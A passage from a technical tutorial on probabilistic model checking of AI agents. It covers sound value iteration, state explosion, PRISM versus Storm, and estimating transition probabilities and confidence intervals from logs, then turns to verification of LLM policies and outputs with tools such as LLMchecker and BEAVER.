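Value iteration adds 0.0006 in the first pass and slightly less in each later pass. If it is set to stop once a pass changes the value by less than 0.001, it stops after the first pass and returns 0.0006. PRISM's default rule stops only when no value changes by more than a millionth of itself. Value iteration then runs for about 6,900 passes and returns 0.5994. The relative error is still about 0.001, a thousand times the threshold, because the result leaves out thousands of tiny later increases.

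This is a known flaw. *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) calls stopping rules based on small differences "formally unsound", and *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem also affects practical benchmarks. The error is dangerous for safety claims because value iteration approaches the answer from below, so it can understate the probability of a failure. If this ending were a forbidden action, the tool would wrongly accept the claim that its probability is below 0.5995.

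Interval iteration solves this by computing a second sequence of values that starts at 1 and falls. The true answer lies between the two sequences, so the tool can stop when they are close enough. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) cites work on this method by Haddad and Monmege and by Baier and colleagues. To make the upper sequence converge, the tool may first have to merge groups of states in which a policy can stay forever. For the server agent, interval iteration needs about 14,300 passes to reach PRISM's default precision. That is above the default limit of 10,000, so the user would get an error message rather than a wrong number.

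Two newer methods usually avoid running a full second sequence:

- Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound slightly above the current values and tests it with one more pass. If no value rises, the guess is a valid bound. For the server agent, a guess of 0.5995 rises and fails the test, while 0.6001 falls and passes.
- Sound value iteration also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided, and uses it to bound what later steps can add. After one check of the server, this probability is 0.999. The method divides the successes so far by the share of decided runs, 0.0006 / 0.001, and gets the exact answer of 0.6.

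The extra computation time is often small. On the Orchard game, Volk and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for ordinary value iteration, 0.018 for optimistic value iteration and 0.24 for policy iteration. Hensel and colleagues ran Storm on 96 benchmarks and counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1%. The default configuration solved 73 and got 4 wrong. With sound methods, Storm also solved 73 but still got 2 wrong, probably because of rounding errors in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. With exact fractions, it got none wrong but solved only 43, mostly because it ran out of time or memory on the others or did not support them. A model of a single agent often has only a few dozen states, so exact arithmetic should be practical there.

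### State explosion

Models grow quickly when a team adds detail. Suppose a coding agent has five stages, a retry counter from 0 to 3, a count of failed test runs from 0 to 5, and four yes/no flags. Its model has up to 5 × 4 × 6 × 16 = 1,920 states. Three such agents working in parallel have up to 1,920³, or about 7 billion, states. Tracking a shared budget of 100 model calls multiplies this upper limit by 101.

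The running time depends on how many passes value iteration needs, as well as on the number of states. In tests by Forejt and colleagues, value iteration took 2.3 seconds on a wireless network model with 1.6 million states but 369 seconds on a consensus protocol with 166,000, because the protocol needed 70,681 passes and the network model needed 825. An agent that loops for a long time can therefore be slow to check even if its model is small.

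Symbolic storage reduces the memory a model needs. The tool represents the transitions as a decision diagram, a graph that tests the state variables one after another and stores identical parts only once. For the full Orchard game, Volk and colleagues stored 44,954 transitions in a diagram with 946 nodes. This works well for a game with one fair die, but according to PRISM's manual, the tool's fully symbolic engine often performs poorly when a model contains many distinct probabilities. A team that measures a separate probability for every state of an agent gets this kind of model.

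State merging, or bisimulation minimisation, combines states that have the same labels and the same probabilities of moving to each group of merged states. It shrank the Orchard model by 95%. The coding agent's ten states become six, because the number of attempts left when the agent submitted a patch makes no difference. If three parallel agents are identical, merging can also combine states that differ only in which agent is which, reducing the number of states by almost a factor of six. Measured probabilities cause problems here too, since two states with rejection rates of 0.349 and 0.351 do not merge even if the difference is only noise. The team can avoid this by pooling the data for both states before building the model.

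Hensel and colleagues describe how Storm handles a budget, or limit on costs, by solving a series of small problems instead of keeping a counter in the state. To use this method, the team attaches a cost to each model call and puts the limit of 100 into the query.

### Choosing between PRISM and Storm

Both tools are free and read the PRISM language, so a team can write a model once and compare the answers.

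| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | explicit lists of states and transitions | JANI (an exchange format), Petri nets, fault trees, explicit lists, Python functions |
| Ways to run it | graphical interface, command line | command line, Python, C++ |
| Main engines | hybrid (default), sparse, explicit, fully symbolic | sparse (default), hybrid, fully symbolic, automatic choice |
| Methods with error bounds | interval iteration | interval, sound and optimistic value iteration |
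| Exact arithmetic | yes, for relatively small models | yes |
| Uncertain models | interval, parametric, partially observable | interval, parametric, partially observable |

The engines differ mainly in how they store the model. An explicit or sparse engine uses a list of transitions, a symbolic engine uses decision diagrams, and a hybrid engine uses a mixture. The two tools name their engines differently, so Storm's hybrid engine corresponds to PRISM's sparse engine. For models learned from traces, which are essentially unstructured lists of transitions, PRISM's manual recommends the explicit engine. It is also the only PRISM engine that supports interval and partially observable models.

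Storm's main advantage for work on agents is that it can be used from Python. Volk and colleagues define the Orchard game as ordinary Python functions that list the available actions and the possible next states. They then check properties, extract a policy and analyse the resulting chain in the same program. A team that already handles its logs in Python can rebuild and recheck its model after every batch of runs. PRISM is easier to explore by hand, because its graphical interface can plot how a result changes with a constant such as the number of attempts. It also has a built-in simulation engine for models too large to build, which Storm lacked in 2020. Volk and colleagues warn that Storm's support for interval and partially observable models is still under development.

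### How small errors grow

The choice of tool matters less than the accuracy of the measured probabilities. Su and Rosenblum point out in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (2013) that most case studies rely on probabilities known from theory, such as those of a fair coin toss. For an agent, almost every probability comes from measurements.

The fundamental matrix shows how far an error can spread. If the transition probabilities among working states change from Q to Q + εΔ, where Δ gives the direction of the change and ε its size, and the success exits stay fixed, the probability of success changes by approximately

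ε · e N Δ N R₊

Here, e N is the expected number of visits to each state, and N R₊ is the probability of success from each state. The effect of an error in one state's row is therefore weighted by the expected number of visits to that state.

The server agent makes 1,000 checks per run on average, so its N is 1,000. If the true probability of a false alarm is 0.0005 per check instead of 0.0004, and the probability of waiting is correspondingly lower, the formula predicts that the share of runs with a correct alarm falls by 1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.6 = 0.06. The exact share falls from 0.6 to 0.0006 / 0.0011, or about 0.545, so an error of 0.0001 changes the result by more than five percentage points. In the coding agent, the same error in the first attempt on the fast route would change the result by only 0.0001 × 0.81, or less than 0.01 percentage points, because no run visits that state twice.

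*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also derives an upper bound on the change, which contains the square of the largest row sum of N. This bound can be far too pessimistic for probabilities of success, because the entries of N R₊ are probabilities and can't exceed 1, so to a first approximation the change grows only in proportion to N. For expected costs, the square is realistic. In the example, the average number of checks falls from 1,000 to 909, while the formula, with a cost of 1 per check in place of R₊, gives a drop of 1,000 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 100.

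The same formula can estimate the effect of a deliberate change, such as adding the fallback search tool the refund team was considering. Suppose the tool turns a quarter of the handovers into repeat calls, raising the probability of a repeat call from 0.25 to 0.30. The estimated gain is 1.33 × 0.05 × 0.72, or 4.8 percentage points, and the exact gain is 5.1. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using such estimates to decide which changes to test in a new benchmark run, not to replace the run.

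Su and Rosenblum use a single condition number to describe how sensitive the result is to errors in each measured row. If a row has condition number κ and its entries are off by a total of δ, the result is off by at most about κδ. The condition number is 500 for the server agent's only row and 0.5 for the coding agent's first fast attempt. A team can use these numbers to decide which states need more data. But they apply only to small errors, because they come from the slope of the result at the measured values. Larger errors require an interval model, which bounds the result over the whole range.

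## Estimating transition probabilities from recorded runs

The coding agent's probabilities have so far been assumptions. A team can estimate them from logs by mapping each step to a state and counting what happened next. For example, if a run contains a rejected attempt on the fast route, a rejected attempt on the careful route, and then a correct patch on the fast route, it adds one to each of three counts. The team then divides each count by the number of times the agent took that action in that state, as in TriCEGAR.

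Suppose the team's logs give these totals:

| Route | attempts | correct | wrong | rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 200 | 120 | 10 | 70 |
| careful | 100 | 45 | 1 | 54 |

Dividing each count by its total gives exactly the probabilities used so far, such as 10/200 = 0.05 for a wrong patch on the fast route. The totals combine first, second and third attempts because the model uses the same probabilities for all three. If a run stops early, for example at a timeout, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* counts its transitions up to that point but no ending. Discarding these runs would remove more long runs than short ones.

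*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns Markov chains from recorded runs of a simulated household agent. Each state is a list of answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. In the paper's example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, so the estimated probability is 16.8%.

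### Smoothing and the Dirichlet posterior

A count of zero becomes a probability of zero, and the model checker then treats the transition as impossible. If the careful route had produced no wrong patch in its 100 attempts, the model would predict that "always careful" never submits one. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a constant α, usually 1, to every count:

P(s, a, s′) = (C(s, a, s′) + α) / (C(s, a) + kα)

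Here k is the number of possible next states. With α = 1, the estimated probability of a wrong patch rises from 5% to 11/203, or 5.4%, on the fast route and from 1% to 2/103, or 1.9%, on the careful route. Over three attempts, the predicted share of wrong patches under "always careful" almost doubles, from 1.8% to 3.5%.

Smoothing can also give positive probability to impossible transitions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds 1 to the transition count for every possible next state in the model, whether or not the agent could move there. In a model with ten working states and two endings, if the logs contain a state 20 times, each transition from it that never occurred gets a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. If the agent only ever moved from that state to three of the twelve states, the other nine together get 28%. As *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path*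 (2017) points out, this kind of smoothing makes every entry of the matrix positive, so the agent in the model can get from any state to any other. The model would then allow transitions that the scaffold prevents, such as an increase in the number of attempts left or a payment without the identity check.

Wang and colleagues therefore smooth only the transitions that a domain expert has declared possible. Bazille, Genest and colleagues also require a list of possible transitions in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (2020). They choose α so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the permitted statistical error. For the careful route and a permitted error of 0.1, their formula gives α = 0.21 instead of 1, and the estimated probability of a wrong patch is 1.2%.

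Adding 1 to every count has a Bayesian interpretation. The Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. If the team initially considers every such list equally likely, its prior is Dirichlet(1, 1, 1). After the 200 fast attempts, its posterior is Dirichlet(121, 11, 71), whose mean is the Laplace estimate. The posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. With 95% probability, the chance of a wrong patch is between 2.7% and 8.9% on the fast route, and between 0.2% and 5.3% on the careful one.

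Under these posteriors, the probability that the careful route has the lower rate of wrong patches is 95%. A second wrong patch in the careful route's 100 attempts would reduce this to 87%. The result also depends on the prior, which here has a mean wrong-patch rate of one third. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) avoid such credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for Markov systems in general.

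### Exact intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval needs no prior. Suppose an outcome occurred k times in n attempts. The lower limit is the probability at which k or more occurrences would have a chance of only δ/2, and the upper limit is the probability at which k or fewer would. In terms of quantiles of the beta distribution, the limits are

q(δ/2; k, n − k + 1) and q(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k)

where q(x; a, b) is the x-quantile for the parameters a and b. If k = 0, the lower limit is 0, and if k = n, the upper limit is 1. Whatever the true probability is, the interval contains it in at least a share 1 − δ of repeated experiments. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that several popular methods, including the plain Wilson interval, achieve this only on average over all possible true values.

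They also compare the Clopper-Pearson interval with the one from Hoeffding's inequality, the usual choice in statistical model checking, which is the estimate plus or minus √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)). The width of the Hoeffding interval doesn't depend on how rare the outcome is. For wrong patches, its upper limit is 14.6% on both routes, while the Clopper-Pearson limit is 9.0% for the fast route and 5.4% for the careful one.

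A 95% interval misses the true value up to 5% of the time, and the coding agent needs six of them. The union bound says that the chance of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, here 30%. For all six to hold together with 95% confidence, the team can allow each a chance of 5%/6, or 0.83%. This makes the intervals wider:

| Outcome | estimate | 95% for each alone | 95% for all together |
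|---|---|---|---|
| fast, correct | 60% | 53–67% | 50–69% |
| fast, wrong | 5% | 2.4–9.0% | 1.8–10.5% |
| fast, rejected | 35% | 28–42% | 26–44% |
| careful, correct | 45% | 35–55% | 32–59% |
| careful, wrong | 1% | 0.03–5.4% | 0.004–7.4% |
| careful, rejected | 54% | 44–64% | 40–67% |

The intervals for wrong patches overlap, whether computed separately or jointly. The true rate could be 4% on both routes, or even higher on the careful one. Data can sometimes distinguish two rates even when their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the rates directly. By Fisher's exact test, if both routes had the same rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the logs aren't yet enough to tell which route produces wrong patches more often. For correct patches, the separate intervals also overlap slightly, but the same test gives about 2%, which is fairly good evidence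 that the fast route produces more of them per attempt. With five times the data and the same proportions, the joint intervals for wrong patches would no longer overlap, since the careful route's would end at 2.9% and the fast route's would begin at 3.4%.

The upper limits also depend on how the team divides the 5%. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard approach, which gives an equal share to every combination of state, action and next state. The coding model has 10 states and 3 actions, so this approach would create 300 shares and raise the upper limit for a wrong patch on the careful route from 7.4% to 11.3%. Where a model uses the same unknown probability in several places, Schnitzer and colleagues pool the counts and compute one interval, which is why six intervals are enough here.

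*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without intervals. A model of sepsis treatment, estimated from patient data, may suggest that a different dose at one step would have prevented a bad outcome. In other models that the same data support, the outcome may happen regardless of the dose. A team that picks the careful route because 1% is less than 5% takes the same kind of risk.

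### Stopping when the interval looks good

The guarantee assumes that the team fixed the number of attempts in advance. If the team instead keeps running the agent until the interval is narrow enough or falls below a limit, each check is another opportunity to stop on a result that is favorable only by chance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports this error in most of the published methods that alternate between sampling and checking. It also shows that some stopping rules of this kind can end with an interval that excludes the true value with probability 1.

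A team that plans to look at the data five times can divide its 5% again and allow 1% per look. Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all hold simultaneously, however long sampling continues. Their tool needed, on average, a fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

### What has to stay fixed

These intervals account only for sampling error. They are valid only if all attempts are independent and have the same outcome probabilities, so the recorded runs have to come from the same conditions in which the team will use the agent.

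The mix of tasks is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose half the logged bugs were easy and half were hard, and the fast route submits a wrong patch in 2% of attempts on easy bugs and 8% on hard ones. The overall rate in the logs is 5%. If 80% of the bugs in deployment are hard, the true rate is 6.8%, and more logs from the old mix would only narrow the interval around 5%. Comparisons between routes can also be biased if the language model chooses the route. It may take the careful route mainly on easy bugs, which would make that route look safer than it is. Assigning routes at random during testing removes this bias.

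A new prompt or model version can change every transition probability, even if the states stay the same. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives separate Markov chains of tool calls for agents running on different language models. For each chain, the researchers pooled data from ten simulated worlds, then repeated the estimate for each world to see how much the probabilities varied. A software team could similarly compare a pooled estimate with separate estimates for each repository or week. If the separate estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the pooled figure is an average over different conditions.

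The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, also has to stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran their household agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 with a fixed prompt template, so their probabilities describe that setup. At temperature 0, repeated runs of one task may be near copies of each other and contain less information than their number suggests. At any temperature, 200 attempts at only 20 bugs also contain less information than 200 attempts would suggest. The tools also need to stay the same, because if a test suite starts to time out more often, the chance of a rejection can change even though the language model has not.

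### Rarely visited states

The width of an interval depends on how often the agent visited the state, not on the total size of the logs. Suppose the team suspects that later attempts are less likely to succeed, and counts them separately. If the agent always took the fast route, its 200 attempts would include roughly 136 first attempts, 47 second and 17 third. If one of the 17 third attempts produced a wrong patch, the 95% interval for the probability of a wrong patch on a third attempt would run from 0.1% to 29%. For a state that the agent never visited, Schnitzer and colleagues use the interval from 0 to 1.

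*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* includes only states with at least 20 visits. This keeps the noisiest estimates out of a diagram, but a safety analysis can't leave out a state because it is rare. Twenty visits is also a small sample. If none of them led to a forbidden action, the upper limit for the probability of that action would still be 17%.

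Only 12% of ordinary runs on the fast route reach a third attempt, so the team would need about 1,600 such runs to observe 200 third attempts. It can avoid most of this work by starting runs from chosen states, for example by saving the agent's context and files after two rejections and restarting from there. The snapshots should come from many different runs, because one state of the model covers many situations and 200 restarts from the same snapshot would estimate the probabilities for only one bug.

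Kueffner and colleagues point out that no finite number of visits to a state can rule out a transition that never occurred, because its probability may be arbitrarily small. To guarantee anything about runs of unlimited length, the team must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for those that are. The team can learn some of what is possible from the code of the agent's scaffold, such as which tools it allows in each state.

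### From transition errors to errors in the answer

In the server example, an error of 0.0001 in one transition changed the final probability by more than five percentage points. Bazille and colleagues derive a limit on this effect for learned Markov chains. For a given target, they consider the group of states from which a run can still reach the target but has not done so. Let ℓ be the smallest number of steps within which the run has some chance of leaving this group from every state in it, and let Cond be the lowest of these chances. If the probabilities in each row are off by at most η in total, the probability of reaching the target is off by less than

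ℓ · η / Cond

The conditioning number B is, apart from a refinement, the largest value of ℓ / Cond over all targets. It is high when an agent can remain undecided for a long time. On the fast route, the coding agent has at least a 65% chance of leaving the undecided states in each attempt, so B is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The server agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving them in each check, so B is 1,000. If a probability of 0.0001 moves from the server agent's correct alarms to its false ones, the row changes by 0.0002 in total, so the error is at most 0.2. The actual change is from 0.6 to 0.5, a difference of 0.1, which is half the limit. Bazille and colleagues found the same factor of two in their own example. Unlike Su and Rosenblum's condition number, their limit holds for large errors as well as small ones, but only if the learned and real chains allow the same transitions.

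From this, they derive how much data is enough to guarantee an error below ε for every property in computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of PCTL without probability bounds. The required number of visits to each state grows with (1.1 · B)², which is about 2.9 for the coding agent and 1.2 million for the server agent. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the coding agent needs about 680 visits to each working state if the team counts the three attempts separately. Few runs reach the third attempt, so collecting that many visits takes about 5,600 runs.

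A guarantee for a single property requires far fewer runs. Bazille and colleagues prove that when a chain is built from observed frequencies, its probability of failure before a run ends equals the share of recorded runs that failed. The chain therefore needs no more runs than a direct estimate of that share, but it is also no more accurate. It is useful for other questions, such as how a different step limit would affect the result.

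In the experiments, rare states increased the number of observed steps required far more than the size of the model did. A system with 200 states and 40,000 transitions required about 18,000 steps for one property and 80,000 for all CTL properties. A system of nine components that fail and get repaired has only 64 states. It required about 1,400 steps for the probability that all nine fail, but 1.87 million for all CTL properties, because some of these properties concern what happens after all nine have failed.

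### How many traces ProbGuard would need

Wang and colleagues applied these results to the chains behind ProbGuard, a monitor that warns when an agent seems likely to enter an unsafe state. They tested it on household tasks and on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, they calculated these requirements:

| Setting | guarantee | B | traces needed |
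|---|---|---|---|
| household, with smoothing | all CTL properties | 1.0–481 | 530 to about 100,000 |
| driving, with smoothing | all CTL properties | 10⁷–10⁸ | impractically many |
| driving, plain frequencies | one reachability property | not needed | 185–1,016 |

B is moderate for household tasks because they move forward from one step to the next. It is very large for a car, which can stay in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps. Using plain frequencies avoids B, but it assigns probability zero to every transition missing from the traces.

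Even the smaller sample-size requirements give weaker guarantees than they appear to. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points, which is too large to check whether an agent fails in fewer than 5% of runs. If the coding agent always takes the fast route, the single-property formula requires about 90 runs to estimate its 7.4% share of wrong patches to within ten points, and about 5,400 runs to within one. The single-property result, as Bazille and colleagues state it, also concerns runs from the initial state, whereas a monitor needs the probability from the current state of a run. Meggendorfer and colleagues question the "Chen bound", the statistical formula behind such counts, because they could not establish how it follows from earlier work or whether it is correct.

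Wang and colleagues used 30 traces per household task or driving scenario, well below all of these requirements. They say they wanted to test whether the warnings are useful with little data, not to certify the learned chains. If none of 30 independent traces reached an unsafe state, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of reaching one would still extend to 11.6%.

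## Querying the language model in every state

When the coding agent's language model picks the route, a team usually needs logs to estimate how often it picks each route and how each route turns out. The team can sometimes learn how often the model picks each route without recording any runs, by querying the model directly. Suppose the scaffold asks the model for a route before each attempt, and the prompt contains only the number of attempts left, which is three, two or one. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, three queries reveal its whole policy. Say it answers "careful" with three attempts left and "fast" with two or one. With those choices fixed, the model checker returns a single probability of 4.65% for a wrong patch instead of a range from 1.8% to 7.4%.

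The outcome probabilities of the routes are still estimated from the logs, so they have sampling error. In a game or simulation with known rules, those probabilities are also exact, so the result has no sampling error.

### From state to prompt to action

Dennis Gross, Helge Spieker and Arnaud Gotlieb built a tool for this case, which they present in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. The user supplies an MDP of the environment in the PRISM language, a language model f, a PCTL property, an encoder I that turns a state into a prompt, and a parser O that turns the model's answer into an action. Together, the encoder, model and parser form a policy:

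π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The policy is memoryless, which means that it depends only on the current state. One of the test tasks is Frozen Lake, a grid of four by four cells in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into one of four holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The tool works as follows:

1. It starts in the initial state and writes it as text. For Frozen Lake, the prompt explains the rules, gives the agent's position and asks for the name of one move.
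2. It sends the prompt to the model and parses the answer. If the answer contains no valid action, the parser uses a default action or reports an error.
3. It looks up the action in the MDP and adds the possible next states with their probabilities. It never builds states that only other actions could reach.
4. It repeats this for every new state. When there are none left, the result is a Markov chain, which Storm solves.

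Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer, and compared them with policies trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The table shows the probability of the bad outcome in each task:

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | agent falls into the water | trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
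| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

On Frozen Lake, an agent that moves at random falls in with probability 0.986, so four of the models did barely better than chance. Mistral's probability is 0, and its chain has four states and ten transitions. The only policy that fits these numbers chooses "up" in every cell of the top row. The agent pushes against the edge of the grid forever, so it never falls in and never reaches the goal. The query `P=? [ F "goal" ]` would have shown this by returning 0. The market task has the same weakness, because a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt.

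In the taxi task, each model's chain has exactly as many transitions as states, so every state has one successor, and a single simulated run would have given the same answer as model checking. DeepSeek's taxi chain has six states, and in two of them the parser found no valid action. The verified policy therefore includes the parser's default action, and a team that changes the parser has to check the agent again.

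### Fixed seeds and random answers

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb fix the random seed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Their exact result therefore describes the policy under one seed. In the earlier example, the coding agent's model picks the fast route 75% of the time. With a fixed seed, each of the three queries returns one route, and the computed share of wrong patches is one of eight values between 1.8% and 7.4%, depending on the seed. If the deployed agent draws fresh random numbers, the correct share is still 6.2%.

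A better approach for such an agent is to keep the probabilities. If the model picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

Σ π(a | s) · T(s, a)(s′)

where the sum runs over all actions. In 2025, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb could not do this because Ollama, the program they used to run the models, did not give access to token probabilities. It now does. According to Ollama's *Generate a response*, a page of its documentation, a user can request the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities. The package documentation on pkg.go.dev sets the limit at 20 tokens, which is plenty for a choice between four moves.

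However, token probabilities are not always action probabilities. If an agent has the tools `search_code` and `search_web`, both names may begin with the same token, whose probability then covers both tools. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on agents that must follow a policy, says that the calculation has to include the complete name and any delimiter after it, unless each action has a single-token code. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability of an action also depends on the reasoning text, and averaging over all possible reasoning texts usually requires sampling.

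### Checking a network that the language model wrote

Fixing the seed may not make a cloud model's answers repeatable. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, notes that cloud services may answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0. His method avoids this problem by using the language model only to write all the weights of a small neural network, which then picks the actions. The language model writes the weights from the environment's PRISM code, the property and a short description. The weights then stay fixed, so anyone can repeat the check and get the same result.

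Small networks of this kind can represent simple rules exactly. If relu(x) is the larger of x and 0, and v is an integer variable such as the fuel level, then

relu(v − c + 1) − relu(v − c)

is 1 when v is at least c and 0 otherwise. Two artificial neurons can therefore test whether the taxi has at least four units of fuel. The language model also lists 5 to 20 states with the actions it intends there, which catches many arithmetic errors before Storm runs. If the network violates the property, the language model receives the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and edits the weights.

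Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Frozen Lake, a market and a taxi task. In all 18 runs, the network reached the best possible probability of success before any repair. On Frozen Lake, that probability is 0.822. The trained policy in the table above has a 0.18 chance of falling in, so it was already close to the optimum if all its other runs reached the goal. The newer models are much more capable than the 2025 models and could read the environment's full code, so their better results don't show that writing weights works better than answering prompts.

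One run shows why counting good answers is not enough. The taxi had to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. The first network chose a best action in only 37.9% of states, but it satisfied this rule with probability 1 because the taxi never reached the states where its mistakes mattered. A repair based on examples raised the share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of satisfying the rule to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker fixed the network. Testing a language model on isolated situations could likewise lead a team to overestimate or underestimate how reliably it follows a rule.

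The result also holds only for the environment that Storm checked. Of six networks written for two taxi jobs, two completed a third job with probability 0. The method suits tasks that a few integers can describe, which rules out agents that have to read a customer's message or a bug report.

### LLMchecker: every text is a state

LLMchecker, from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* by the same three researchers, models text generation itself. A state is the text so far, and each transition adds one token with the probability that the language model assigns to it. The Markov assumption holds exactly, because the state contains the model's entire input. The user chooses a starting text, a number L of tokens to generate and a function that scores each text, for example by counting male and female words. PCTL properties refer to these scores.

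With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible texts after five tokens. LLMchecker therefore keeps only the most likely tokens at each step. It adds them in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold α, but never keeps more than k. If p₁, p₂, … are the token probabilities from highest to lowest, the number of tokens kept is

min(k, j), where j is the smallest number with p₁ + … + pⱼ ≥ α

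Suppose the most likely tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. With α = 0.8, LLMchecker keeps the first three, which total 0.85. With k = 2, it keeps only the first two, which total 0.75. The remaining probability, 0.15 or 0.25, leads to a terminal state that stands for all the texts LLMchecker doesn't explore.

These losses add up. If the limit k never cuts off the selection early, each step keeps at least a share α, so the explored texts have a total probability of at least α^L, as Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, point out. If k does cut it off, this guarantee no longer holds. For the main LLMchecker experiments, it is often weak to begin with:

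| Property | α | k | L | α^L | computed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text leans male | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 33% | Mistral-7B 0.0365, Gemma-2B 0.0020 |
| text is close to a copyrighted passage | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 59% | Gemma-7B 0.33, Gemma-2B 0.06 |
| text becomes positive | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 66% | Gemma-7B 0.10, Llama-2-7B 0.01 |
| text stays readable | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 0.6% | Gemma-2B 0.016, Llama-2-7B 0.000 |

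For properties of the form "eventually", the computed probability is a lower bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact: the bad texts in a partly explored tree can't be more likely than all bad texts together. The upper bound has to include everything unexplored, so for Mistral, the true probability of a male-leaning text could be anywhere from 0.0365 to about 0.71, even if k never cut off the selection. The copyright result for Gemma-7B is informative because a lower bound of 0.33 is enough to show a problem, but a result of 0 does not prove that the model never produces biased text.

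The readability test is harder to interpret. If the terminal state doesn't count as readable, "always readable" fails there, and the result can't exceed the share of texts explored, which may be below 1%. The 0.016 for Gemma-2B might then mean that all the explored texts were readable, or that only some were.

One experiment tested the effect of lowering k from a practically unlimited value to 9. The number of states fell from 9,637 to 499, and Gemma-2B's probability of male-leaning text over the next two tokens fell from 0.005 to 0.004. This is encouraging, but the discarded probability can grow with every further token.

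### Bounds that include the unexplored texts

The verifier *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a property. It always expands the most likely unfinished text and sorts finished texts into those that satisfy the property and those that violate it. The lower bound is the total probability of the satisfying texts, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating ones. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the search.

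Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on answers of up to 32 tokens. Each prompt took about two minutes. With the same budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples answers. But the bounds can remain far apart. For Qwen3-4B, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic answer were 0.684 and 0.908.

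Long outputs are the main obstacle for both tools. For five tokens from Mistral, LLMchecker needed about 255,000 states. On a server with data-centre graphics processors, it took more than six hours to build the tree and almost seven more to construct and check the chain. Kapoor and colleagues process all texts of equal length together, which saves time but doesn't make the tree smaller. A patch or an email can have hundreds of tokens, so neither LLMchecker nor Kapoor and colleagues' tool can cover everything an agent writes. They could cover the name of the next tool the agent calls, if the model gives it without reasoning first. Each action's probability would then lie in a small interval that accounts for the unexplored probability.

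### Cost, wording and access

The time needed to query every state depends on the number of different prompts and how long the model takes to answer each one. If states differ only in variables that the prompt leaves out, the same answer can be reused for all of them. The market chain for Llama 3.2 had 691 states and took about 11 minutes. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake. Including the agent's history in the prompt greatly increases the number of queries, because every history becomes a separate state. If each step can return one of ten tool results, there are a million histories after six steps.

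The wording of the prompt is another source of error. LLMchecker's developers replaced "player" in "The player won because" with "athlete", "champ", "contestant" and "jock". The probability of male-leaning text changed considerably and was highest for "athlete" and "champ". "You have three attempts left" and "You have used none of your three attempts" describe the same state of the coding agent, but the model might choose a different route for each. A team can repeat the check with several wordings, or treat the wording as an open choice in the MDP so that the maximum probability of failure covers all of them.

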